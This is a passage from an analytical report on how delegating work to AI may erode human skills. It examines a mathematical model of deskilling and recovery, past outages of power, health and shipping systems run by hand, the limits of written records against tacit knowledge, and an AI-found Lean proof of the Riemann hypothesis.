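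Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults who were learning to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code, and found that AI help can affect how much people learn, depending on how they use it. Gan and Gan rightly treat this as evidence about forming a skill, not about how fast an established one fades. The less experienced doctors in Norway are a milder example. They found more polyps while the software was pointing them out, but after months of this help they were not significantly better without it than they had been before.

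Studies can mislead about recovery if they don't separate people who have lost a skill from people who never learned it. Suppose a hospital tests its radiologists without AI and half of them fail. A refresher course may be enough if they are fifty-year-olds who read scans unaided until 2024. If they are thirty-year-olds who have always had AI, the hospital has to train them almost from the start. It then needs experienced teachers and faces a training lag, the time from starting to train someone until that person's work counts.

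The share of workers who learned their job without an AI chatbot falls every year as older workers retire. In a hypothetical power company with 40 engineers and 40-year careers, one engineer retires at the start of each year and a beginner replaces them. Everyone who joined before 2023 learned the job without a chatbot, so their share in any later year is 1 − (year − 2023)/40.

| Year | Engineers trained before 2023 | Share | Engineers trained since |
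|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 100% | 0 |
| 2030 | 33 | about 82% | 7 |
| 2043 | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| 2055 | 8 | 20% | 32 |
| 2063 | 0 | 0% | 40 |

In 2030 the company would have almost five potential teachers for each engineer who might need teaching. By 2055 it would have one teacher for every four learners, and the youngest teachers would be within eight years of retiring. The teachers would also be out of practice. An engineer who joined in 2022 and handed the work to AI in 2027 would have five years of unaided experience, followed by 28 years without doing the work by 2055.

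These figures depend on simple assumptions. In a trade where people stay for only 20 years, half of the workers trained before 2023 would be gone by 2033. Many people who start after 2023 will also learn to work unaided, because their teachers insist on it or their jobs make little use of AI. The share can also mislead because it doesn't show how many people remain. If the company had stopped hiring in 2023, all of its engineers in 2043 would have trained before chatbots, but there would be only 20 of them.

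### A model in which recovery takes centuries

Park and colleagues, three electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, have tried to turn such intuitions into a mathematical model. They reach an alarming conclusion. A society that delegated its work to AI for a decade, they write, would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their main equation describes how human capability changes over time:

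dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full) |
| dH/dt | How fast human capability is rising or falling |
| D | The share of tasks that people delegate to AI, from 0 to 1 |
| α (alpha) | How fast people learn from practice |
| β (beta) | How fast people forget what they delegate |
| ε (epsilon) | A small capacity to relearn from nothing, for example through schools; usually 0.01 |

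The part before the minus sign is learning. It includes (1 − D) because people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, (H + ε) because they learn faster if they already know something, and (1 − H) because they learn more slowly as they approach full capability. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which grows with the share of work that people delegate.

The paper's simulations normally use α = 0.05 and β = 0.03. With those values, a group at half of full capability that delegates half of its tasks loses skill slowly, because forgetting (0.0075 per time step) slightly exceeds learning (0.0064). If it delegates only 40%, learning exceeds forgetting and the group improves.

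A second equation describes how much people delegate. They delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and when the people around them are delegating more. Delegating makes people worse at the work, which gives them more reason to delegate. For any K below 1, the two equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep their full capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and can do nothing themselves.

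Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps for different values of K. Average human capability stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.8, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and less than 0.05 at 0.95. They place a critical threshold near K = 0.85, where capability falls most steeply.

In the equations alone, the outcome where people keep their skill disappears only when K reaches 1. The sharp drop in the simulation comes earlier, at 0.85, because random variation pushes some people so far towards dependence that they get stuck there. Changing the assumptions moves this threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92.

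The practical meaning of the 0.85 threshold for K is also unclear. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI's scores on tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by those of human experts. GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023, with 0.86, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. No general collapse of human skill has followed, but this is little evidence against the model, which doesn't predict when a collapse should occur. Exam scores are a poor guide to how much of a job people will hand over to AI, though, and Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact.

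### Does the model support the claim?

The claim that recovery takes centuries can be tested with the model's own equation. Suppose that AI disappears, so that D = 0, and that people start with no capability at all. Solving the equation gives the time they need to reach a capability of 0.8:

T = ln[(0.8 + ε)/(0.2ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

This comes to about 5.9/α when ε is 0.01 and about 2.4/α when ε is 0.25, the value Park and colleagues associate with what individuals still remember.

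Park and colleagues give a much longer timescale for recovery, 1/(αε). With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, they say people would need about 2,000 time units to get from zero capability to 0.5, but their equation gives about 92. Reaching full capability would take 2,000 units if learning stayed at its initial rate, but in this model learning speeds up as people regain capability. The paper also reports a recovery time of 77.8 units for ε = 0.01, which contradicts the 2,000 figure too.

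The correct formula contains the logarithm of 1/ε, so even a drastic cut in the capacity to relearn from nothing has a limited effect. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens the recovery from 5.9/α to 8.3/α, whereas the paper's formula would make it ten times as long. The result therefore depends mostly on α, the learning rate, for which Park and colleagues use three very different values:

| Where the value is used | α | Time from 0 to 0.8 if ε = 0.01 | Time from 0 to 0.8 if ε = 0.25 |
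|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to school test scores | 0.013 | 457 units | 187 units |
| Simulations | 0.05 | 119 units | 49 units |
| Estimates of forgetting in four fields | 1.0 | 5.9 units | 2.4 units |

Only the value of 0.013 comes from data. Park and colleagues estimated it from mathematics scores in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. They used the share of each country's population that was online as a stand-in for D, which assumes that everyone with an internet connection had a machine do their mathematics. The model fits the scores closely, but much of that fit probably comes from large, stable gaps between countries such as Indonesia and Finland. Scores can also fall because of the pandemic, curriculum changes or migration, and Park and colleagues accept that their analysis cannot show cause and effect.

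The time unit in this fit must be a year. In a country where 90% of people are online, the fitted values lower an average score by about 1.6 points per unit. That is 30 points over 19 years, close to the actual 28-point fall in the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If the unit were a month, the score would fall by more than 200 points.

With α = 0.013 per year, the equation greatly underestimates how fast children learn in school. A child who started from nothing, with no internet, would need about 400 years to reach a capability of 0.64, which corresponds to the average score in 2003. Real children reach it after roughly ten years of school. If α is set high enough to match them, recovery from nothing to 0.8 takes about twelve years instead of about 460.

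α describes how national averages drift from one test to the next, not how fast people learn. Park and colleagues could reply that they are modelling a whole society, which might have no teachers left. That is a fair concern, but α doesn't capture it, because they fitted it to countries that had plenty of teachers.

The other half of the claim, that a decade is enough to cause the damage, has a similar problem. In the fit to school scores, people forget so slowly (β = 0.004 per year) that they would lose only 4% of their capability in a decade of complete delegation, and losing half would take more than 170 years. With the values from the simulations, a group that started with full capability and delegated everything for ten years could get back to a capability of 0.8 in less than twelve years, whether a time step stands for a day, a month or a year.

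An estimate that people would lose skills within a decade and take centuries to recover them has to combine fast forgetting from one dataset with slow learning from another. At the colonoscopy estimate of 2% a week, people would lose nearly all their skill in ten years. This assumes that the whole fall in the Polish study was lost skill and that the loss would continue at the same pace.

The other estimates of forgetting are also flawed. Park and colleagues treat a study in which 38% of pilots failed certain tasks as showing a 38% loss of capability over 20 years. They also treat the 17% gap in Bastani and colleagues' experiment on students as forgetting, although the students had probably never learned the material.

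The model still describes a real danger. A group in which nobody can do a job has no one to learn from, so it recovers more slowly than one that has kept a few experts. Park and colleagues are probably right that training programmes, records and apprenticeships matter most when capability is low.

But nobody can use their equation to calculate how many years a recovery would take without first measuring α for the work in question. Hospitals, airlines and power companies already have much of the data for jobs that people still learn without AI, because they know how long a beginner takes to learn to work alone. Those records would give a better estimate than test scores and internet use, if the organisations collect them while they still train people that way.

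## Could essential services run by hand at short notice?

Retraining takes weeks at best, but a hospital that loses its systems at one in the morning has patients arriving at eight. For the first hours to months after a loss of AI, a service would have to run with the people it already employs and whatever they can reach. No essential service has yet had to do this because it lost AI, but several have kept running after losing their ordinary computers. That loss is harsher in one respect, because losing AI would leave email, databases and control screens working.

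### What manual operation needs

Suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose and runs the pumps at a town's water works, and one night it stops. Whether the crew can take over depends on five things:

- They need controls they can reach. A person can turn a valve that has a handwheel, but not one that moves only when software tells it to.
- They need current data from outside the failed system, such as a gauge on the tank or last night's readings on paper.
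- They need written procedures that give the right dose for each rate of flow, because nobody has worked it out for years.
- There have to be enough of them. One person can watch an automatic plant overnight but can't stand at four pumps.
- They need a way to communicate, since the person reading the gauge may be a kilometre from the person turning the valve.

Having more of one resource rarely makes up for lacking another. For example, ten extra workers at a water treatment plant don't help if nobody knows how much chlorine is already in the tank.

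### Ukraine's power distributors, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers used the control software at three Ukrainian electricity distributors to open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect substations to the grid. Operators watched the cursors move across their screens. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a report by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, that drew on interviews with staff. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) put the number of substations affected at 27 or more, while Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) put it above 50.

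The attackers also tried to stop the companies from switching the power back on. They ruined the converters that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, wiped computers, and flooded a call centre with thousands of bogus calls. Sobczak and Behr (2016) reported in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that at 6 p.m. the attackers cut the backup power to a control centre, which then couldn't restart its computers.

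The companies sent engineers to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and all three restored power within three to six hours. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that one of them, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations and 80,000 customers from about 15:30 and had reconnected everyone by 18:56. Remote control took far longer to return. Idaho National Laboratory found that crews were still operating the substations by hand more than two months later.

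Recovery was possible because the breakers still worked, had controls on site, and were familiar to the crews. Control-room staff could do almost nothing from their desks, and even with new computers they could not have sent commands through a dead converter. SANS, a security training organisation, warned that utilities with more automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The Ukrainian crews already knew how to switch manually, so the case doesn't show how crews who had only seen remote switching would have done.

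The companies were also lucky. The day was unusually mild for December, hospitals had generators, and many Ukrainians were used to power cuts.

SANS analysts reported seeing many power companies lose their control software without a blackout, because electricity keeps flowing until something opens a breaker. A local network that lost an AI system helping to run it could therefore keep supplying power, at least until a fault occurred. This doesn't apply to balancing a national grid, where operators have to keep matching supply to demand.

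### Ireland's health service, May 2021

At about one in the morning on Friday 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted files across the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. Hospitals began reporting problems before three. To contain the attack, the HSE switched off all its computer systems, including the undamaged ones. Staff lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones, according to the official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). They used pen and paper, mobile phones and fax machines instead.

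The least computerised services coped best. Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) interviewed 36 staff in groups for *A resilient workforce*. One, from a service that still used paper records, called the effect "negligible". Many hospital staff had never kept paper records, so more experienced colleagues had to train them to use the new forms. Backup systems held only the last 7 to 15 days of basic patient data, which soon went out of date.

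In cancer care, chemotherapy mostly continued because Ireland had not yet introduced electronic prescribing for it nationally, but radiotherapy stopped at all five public centres. Radiotherapy machines can't treat a patient until software loads that patient's plan, so manual skill would not have helped. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) describes what the departments did next.

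The attack had interrupted the treatment of 513 patients, and the hospitals could not look up who they were. The hospitals appealed through the national media for patients to call, then asked callers how many sessions they had already had. Staff rang family doctors and searched bins of confidential waste for printouts. Moore and colleagues found that in some cases clinicians had to reconstruct very high-dose treatments from memory.

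A national team gave priority to the patients a delay would harm most, such as those with certain cancers of the head, neck or cervix. Private hospitals, which the attack had not affected, took the emergencies. The most urgent patients missed one to three working days of treatment in the Dublin network and at least six in Cork. All five centres were treating patients again by 30 May, but they were still at half capacity in early June.

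The attackers made the wider recovery possible on 20 May, when they posted a link to a key that would unlock the files, although the HSE had refused to pay. Even with the key, the HSE had unlocked only about 47% of its servers by 14 June and did not finish until 21 September. PwC thought that recovery without the key would probably have taken considerably longer, and that much data might have been lost because the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only from time to time. The HSE also had no list of which systems to restore first. Its emergency plans covered storms, pandemics and terrorist attacks, but assumed that the computers would keep working.

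The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). That figure excludes the voluntary hospitals, which are separate bodies, and the staff time spent keeping paper records and typing them up afterwards. The HSE also could not retrieve some of its data. It estimated that better security would cost almost €657 million over seven years, but most of that would pay for defences it had lacked, so the estimate isn't a measure of the harm.

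The greatest strain may have been on staff time. One clinician told Moore and colleagues about working 16 hours or more a day and still waking at four in the morning in a cold sweat over the decisions made. Participants found the attack more stressful than the pandemic up to then. People can work like that for a few weeks, roughly as long as the worst of the disruption lasted.

### Maersk, June 2017

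In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software, wiped computers across the Danish shipping company Maersk. The ships could still sail, but port terminals lost the software that showed what each ship was carrying. Clerks could not tell which of 15,000 containers held medicine just by looking at them. Staff took bookings through private email and WhatsApp accounts, kept track of cargo in spreadsheets, and taped paper documents to containers.

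Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that shipping volume had fallen by only 20%. He also said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months. The journalist Andy Greenberg described a slightly slower recovery in *Wired* in 2018, reporting that most staff waited almost two weeks before the company began to return computers. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

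The rebuilding depended on one copy that survived by chance. According to Greenberg, Maersk had backups of most of its servers but not of its domain controllers, the machines that record who may use the network. It had about 150 of these, which constantly copied one another so that any of them could replace the rest. NotPetya wiped them all except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who took it to Britain. The other copies couldn't serve as backups because they were all connected to the system that failed.

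### The old system came back

In Ukraine, in Ireland and at Maersk, people worked by hand until the old system returned, so it made sense to postpone some work. An Irish clinic could move a low-risk appointment from May to July and expect to have its records back by then. After a lasting loss of AI, the clinic would have to decide which appointments to stop offering.

Each organisation also had people who still knew how to do the work by hand. In Irish hospitals, older staff could teach the others how to keep paper charts. Those older staff would have retired if the attack had come thirty years later.

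Help also came from places the failure had not affected, such as the private hospitals in Ireland and the office in Ghana. In a withdrawal, an organisation might get similar help from a partner abroad that still has AI, but in a lasting loss its partners would be short of capacity too.

Finally, all three still employed a full workforce. The HSE and the organisations it funded had about 130,000 staff, because their computers stored and moved information but did not replace nurses. A service that has handed most of its work to AI may no longer have enough staff to do that work by hand.

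### A hundred people for five hundred jobs

Imagine a benefits office that handles 10,000 cases a day. AI deals with 80% of them, and 100 people deal with the other 2,000, at 20 each. Without AI, the office would need 10,000 ÷ 20 = 500 people. If it can't find any of the other 400, it has to turn away 8,000 cases a day.

The true gap could be larger, because people slow down when they work with unfamiliar procedures. It could also be smaller, because AI probably handled the easy cases, and someone who does 20 hard ones a day might manage 40 easy ones. In that case the office would need 200 more people instead of 400. It still couldn't train them by the end of the week, and its experienced staff would handle fewer cases while they taught.

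The office can sort its cases by urgency. Suppose 1,000 of each day's cases can't wait until tomorrow, 3,000 can wait a week, and 6,000 can wait a month or more. Somebody has to look at every case to find the urgent ones. At one minute per case, sorting takes 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for 21 people. The other 79 can handle 1,580 cases, enough for all the urgent ones and 580 of those that can wait a week. But 3,000 cases that can wait a week arrive every day, so some miss their deadline from the ninth day on.

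Sorting protects the people who would suffer most from a delay, but it takes staff time and adds no capacity. Degraded operation adds capacity by reducing the work on each case. At 20 cases in an eight-hour day, each one takes 24 minutes. If the office approves small claims from the form alone and leaves the checks for later, it might cut this to eight minutes.

| What the office does | People handling cases | Cases each | Handled per day | Left over per day |
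|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes cases as they come | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Sorts by urgency | 79 | 20 | 1,580, including all 1,000 urgent ones | 8,420 |
| Sorts, and spends a third of the time on each | 79 | 60 | 4,740, including all 4,000 due within a week | 5,260 |
| Finds and trains 400 more people | 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 0 |

With both measures, the original 100 people can meet every deadline of a week or less. They will make more mistakes, though, and after 30 days almost 158,000 less urgent cases will be waiting. If AI won't be restored, the office has to hire people or permanently give up part of its work.

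Irish hospitals used both methods. They asked patients to phone before coming in, which let the patients do some of the sorting. Radiotherapy departments already had urgency categories and a pandemic plan for treating patients at reduced capacity, so they didn't have to invent rules during the crisis. They also considered simpler treatment plans, which need less imaging but can carry a higher risk of later complications. Flavin and colleagues report that staff recovered enough information to avoid using these plans. A benefits office would have to decide in advance which checks it could skip, because a tired clerk facing a queue would struggle to judge that well.

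### What has to restart first

Some services can't restart until others have. Most power stations, for example, need electricity for their own pumps and controls, so they can't start on their own after a blackout. When mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025, operators restarted the grid using hydroelectric stations that can start unaided and power lines from France and Morocco, where the grids were still running.

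The first line from France was live again by 12:44 and the one from Morocco by 13:04, according to the timeline of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. As the operators extended the live network from these points, they had to add customers and generation together, because too much demand at once would have brought down the part they had just restored. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, fifteen and a half hours after the failure. CEOE, the Spanish employers' federation, put the cost at about €1.6 billion.

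The operators had working computers throughout, so they were not running the grids by hand. But neither country had ever had to restart its whole grid, and nobody on shift could have done it from memory. The operators relied on plans engineers had written beforehand and on spare power from neighbouring countries.

A simplified list of what other services need shows why power comes early:

| Service | What it needs before it can restart | What can keep it going meanwhile |
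|---|---|---|
| Power | Communications between control rooms and crews | Hydroelectric stations that start unaided; the operator's own phone lines |
| Communications | Power | Batteries and generators |
| Water | Power for the pumps | Water towers and reservoirs |
| Payments | Power and communications | Cash |
| Fuel | Power for the pumps; payments | Tanks on site; written IOUs |
| Health care | All of the above | Generators, stored water and paper records |

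Planners can work out a restart order from such a list. They restart every service that doesn't depend on anything still down, cross it off, and repeat. Here they can't begin, because power and communications depend on each other.

Power and communications each depend on the other, so one of them needs a backup that works independently. If the grid operator has its own phone lines with their own batteries, it can restore power first, followed by communications, then water and payments, then fuel, and finally health care. The batteries have to outlast the repair. If crews need six hours to restore power and their phone batteries last four, they will lose contact before they finish. The attackers in Ukraine seem to have understood this, since they scheduled the backup power for a phone system to switch off. SANS and E-ISAC advised utilities to set up other means of communication, keep spare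 parts, and be able to run the network as separate islands until they can reconnect it.

Services also can't restart in the order people need them. In the example, health care restarts last because it depends on all the other services, but patients can't wait. Hospitals therefore need enough stored fuel and water to last until the other services are running again.

Restarting too much at once can cause a second failure in computer systems, as it can in power grids. During a two-day outage in 2023 at Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other firms, many services restarted together and overwhelmed the systems they connected to, according to Noam's *Into the next generation of digital protection*. Restarting can also require many workers. After a faulty security update in 2024, Delta Air Lines had to reset more than 40,000 servers manually, cancelled over 5,000 flights in five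 days, and lost $500 million. If each server took fifteen minutes, the resets alone would have taken 250 people five eight-hour days.

Noam expects AI systems to increasingly coordinate other AI systems, and thinks that if the coordinating systems broke down, fixing them might take days. That may be optimistic, since Ireland's health service needed four months to restore ordinary software after a ransomware attack, even though its engineers understood the software and had the decryption key.

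AI could also add circular dependencies that nobody has yet mapped. Suppose a power company's repair crews rely on an AI service to locate faults, and a fault cuts off power to the data centre that runs the service. The crews then need the service to find the fault, but the service can't run until they repair it. One engineer who can find the fault without AI is enough to break the loop.

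## Can written records replace experienced people?

If no such engineer is left, the power company has to train one from its manuals, drawings and fault logs. How well that works depends on how much of the skill is explicit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people can put into words, symbols or drawings. The classic studies of this question, in laser physics, programming and nuclear weapons, conclude that explicit knowledge alone is rarely enough.

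### Laboratories that could not build a laser from the literature

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The parts cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five North American laboratories that had helped them.

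None of the people Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned another laboratory that had a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked there. Two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser also failed. One group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

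Rivalry was part of the trouble. Scientists answered visitors' questions but didn't volunteer what the visitors hadn't thought to ask, and they wrote the early articles mainly to show that they had succeeded first. An archive written to help its readers would not have this problem.

A harder problem was that the builders did not know which details mattered. A Canadian scientist saw that another laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer, a part that people then thought insignificant. Builders could also waste effort on details that did not matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Two other laboratories succeeded with cruder electrodes. One filed them roughly to shape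 from templates, and the other, in America, used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins argues that some of what scientists know cannot be written down, even in principle. The laser study better supports the weaker claim that people leave out important things without noticing, because someone could have written "banister rail will do" if anyone had known it.

The study is also a poor test of how well good instructions work. A later article on the laser gave scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and directions for making a special cutting tool. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first phoned the article's authors to check the tolerances, and Collins published before the outcome was known. Collins also warns that tacit knowledge is unusually easy to see in such a new field, because nobody had picked up the necessary skills as a student. Most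 of the work that people would have to recover after losing AI is in older fields, and colleges already teach much of the background. However, the laser is not the only example, as Collins (2001) blamed missing tacit knowledge for at least part of a delay in another set of physical measurements.

### When a program dies

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main thing programmers produce is their own understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world. He called this understanding a theory. A programmer who has it can explain what each part of the code is for, why it is written that way, and how best to change it when circumstances change.

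Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group A gave them the annotated code, a lot of written design discussion and personal advice.

Even with the documentation, group B proposed patches in several major cases that would have wrecked the compiler's design. The compiler already had facilities for the job, and the documentation discussed them at length. Group A's members spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

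In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. It can keep running and giving useful results for years, and the loss shows only when somebody needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. New programmers can acquire the understanding by working closely with people who have it, but Naur thought that recovering it from documents alone was "strictly impossible". He advised that a new team discard the code and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than reviving the old program and might cost less.

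Naur's evidence is much too weak to support that conclusion. He relied on two cases that he had seen or heard about at first hand, the compiler and a 200,000-line program for monitoring factories. The people who diagnosed faults in the monitoring program relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not imagine any further document that would help them. In the compiler case, programmers who had never had group A's guidance were still able to modify the program. They spoiled a good design, but a hospital that had lost AI would gladly accept badly designed software if it worked.

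A new team may also form a different theory that is good enough. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics replies to Naur that traces in a program's code pass on part of the theory behind it. Naur's claim is convincing if "revival" means getting back exactly what the first team knew, but people recovering from a loss of AI would rarely need that.

### Reinventing the bomb

Nuclear weapons provide a larger body of evidence, because several countries have had to repeat work that another had already done. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if design work stopped and the old designers trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would then have to reinvent much of the technology.

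MacKenzie's fuller account, in *Knowing Machines*, describes how badly even the first designers misjudged the work. An early plan for the laboratory at Los Alamos provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had expected to be easy. Designers interviewed decades later thought a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to put the necessary judgement into a classified textbook and found it impossible.

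Later programmes started with very different amounts of help:

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description of the American design, from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
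| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but no detailed design |

The Soviet and British teams set out to copy the American design, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The head of the Soviet design team recalled that his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff.

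However, these dates are a poor measure of how much the records helped. Britain had the most help but still took longer than the Soviet Union, which gave the work higher priority and more resources. Each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, which took an enormous industrial effort, and MacKenzie accepts that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. The American designers also had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, since many of them were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests.

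The same history can also be read more hopefully, because the first test by each of these later countries seems to have succeeded. The Soviet, French and Chinese teams managed this without working alongside anyone from a successful programme. They knew from the start that a bomb could be built, which kept them from giving up or pursuing every alternative. Records may also be a better substitute for experience in design than in manufacture. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment of the 1960s in which three young physicists with no knowledge of weapons had to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but the experiment did not require anyone to build the bomb.

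A country would also have to recover more than skill. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. Likewise, a perfect archive of a chip factory would be of little use to a country that had no supplier for the chemicals the factory needs.

### People who rebuilt without meeting the makers

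People have rebuilt complicated machines without help from those who made them. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and Stalin ordered his engineers to copy them. The engineers took one apart, flew another, and kept the third intact for comparison. Without drawings or advice from Boeing, they built a copy, the Tu-4, which first flew in 1947.

In the 1840s Charles Babbage designed Difference Engine No. 2, a mechanical calculator that he never built. Engineers at London's Science Museum worked from his drawings, with no working example to copy, and completed the calculating part in 1991, 120 years after his death. They had to correct several mistakes in the drawings. They could tell when the machine worked because it produced mathematical tables whose correct values were already known.

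Software can give an even stricter test, because a reconstruction can be compared with the original byte for byte. Fans of the 1996 video game *Super Mario 64* had only the finished game, whose machine instructions are very hard for people to read. By 2019 they had written readable source code that compiled into an identical file. They still had to guess why the original programmers had made many of their choices.

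All three groups had plenty of related skill and years to do the work, and nobody depended on the result in the meantime. The Soviet Union, for example, already had an aircraft industry. A hospital that needed its pharmacy system back within a month would have none of these advantages.

The Soviet engineers and the *Super Mario 64* fans also had good ways of finding their mistakes. The engineers could compare each part of their copy with the original, and the fans could compare one small piece of code at a time. The laser builders could test whether their laser fired, but a failure didn't show them which part was wrong. Records are much more useful when they include a way to check each part separately, because a newcomer can then find what the instructions left out.

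### When AI reads the code, who writes the explanations?

Naur assumed that somebody understood a program when it was new. That may no longer be true of programs written by AI agents. Agents can also read code directly, so they depend less on written explanations than a new employee would. If a programmer wants to know why a billing program waits two seconds before retrying a payment, an agent can read the code and offer a reason. The programmer then has little need to write it down. But the agent's answer may be a guess, because the real reason might have been a quirk of one bank's computers in 2019.

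Nobody knows how many teams have stopped writing explanations, but the temptation is obvious, and the damage would stay hidden while the agents were available. An AI system that maintains a program does the job of Naur's team, so a lasting loss of AI would be like breaking up the teams behind a huge number of programs on the same day. Naur's advice to start again would also become much less attractive. With AI, one engineer could supervise a rewrite of Bun in eleven days, but people without AI would have to choose a few programs to rewrite and keep the rest running as best they could.

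Codepoetics thinks that language models lack a theory of the programs they work on, and so tend to extend them in odd ways, but that they are "rather inhumanly good" at following the traces of theory in existing code. If so, agents could keep a poorly explained program working long after its human owners could no longer take it over.

### A proof that people have checked but not understood

Mathematics now has an extreme example of a result with no usable explanation. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. There was no paper for people to read, and Torres (2026) reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann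 Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who studied ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need a century to finish.

Checking took about a day. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes, volunteers had to establish four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it, because it was part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
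- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, with no definition quietly changed. Two independent tools confirmed this.
- Every step follows from the rules of logic. Several checking programs, written separately and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Nobody needs to know why a proof works to check it with Lean, a program that compares each step with a fixed set of rules. The result is still certain, and it would remain so after a loss of AI because Lean runs on ordinary computers.

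Understanding has come more slowly. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a result about fluid flow with a proof that people can read, and the least was the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders outlined the Riemann hypothesis proof within a day. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and traces the difficulty to one hard estimate, but an outline like this doesn't teach anyone to construct such a proof.

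On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check. At ten seconds a line, one person reading full-time would need almost 24 years for the original and a little over five weeks for the short version. Following the mathematics would take far longer. The same group also made an edition meant to be readable, which has 300,000 lines, about four times as many as the compact one, because explanations take up space.

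Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. Two days after the proof came out, the guide was 265 pages long. It still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright, and it takes some of its inputs from the Lean code.

AI can make documentation better as well as worse. It produced an unreadable proof of 17 million lines, then within days helped people shorten it and begin explaining it. Without AI, mathematicians would have had only ordinary software to help them understand the original. Organisations that want explanations of what their AI systems have built should therefore produce them now, while AI can do most of the writing.

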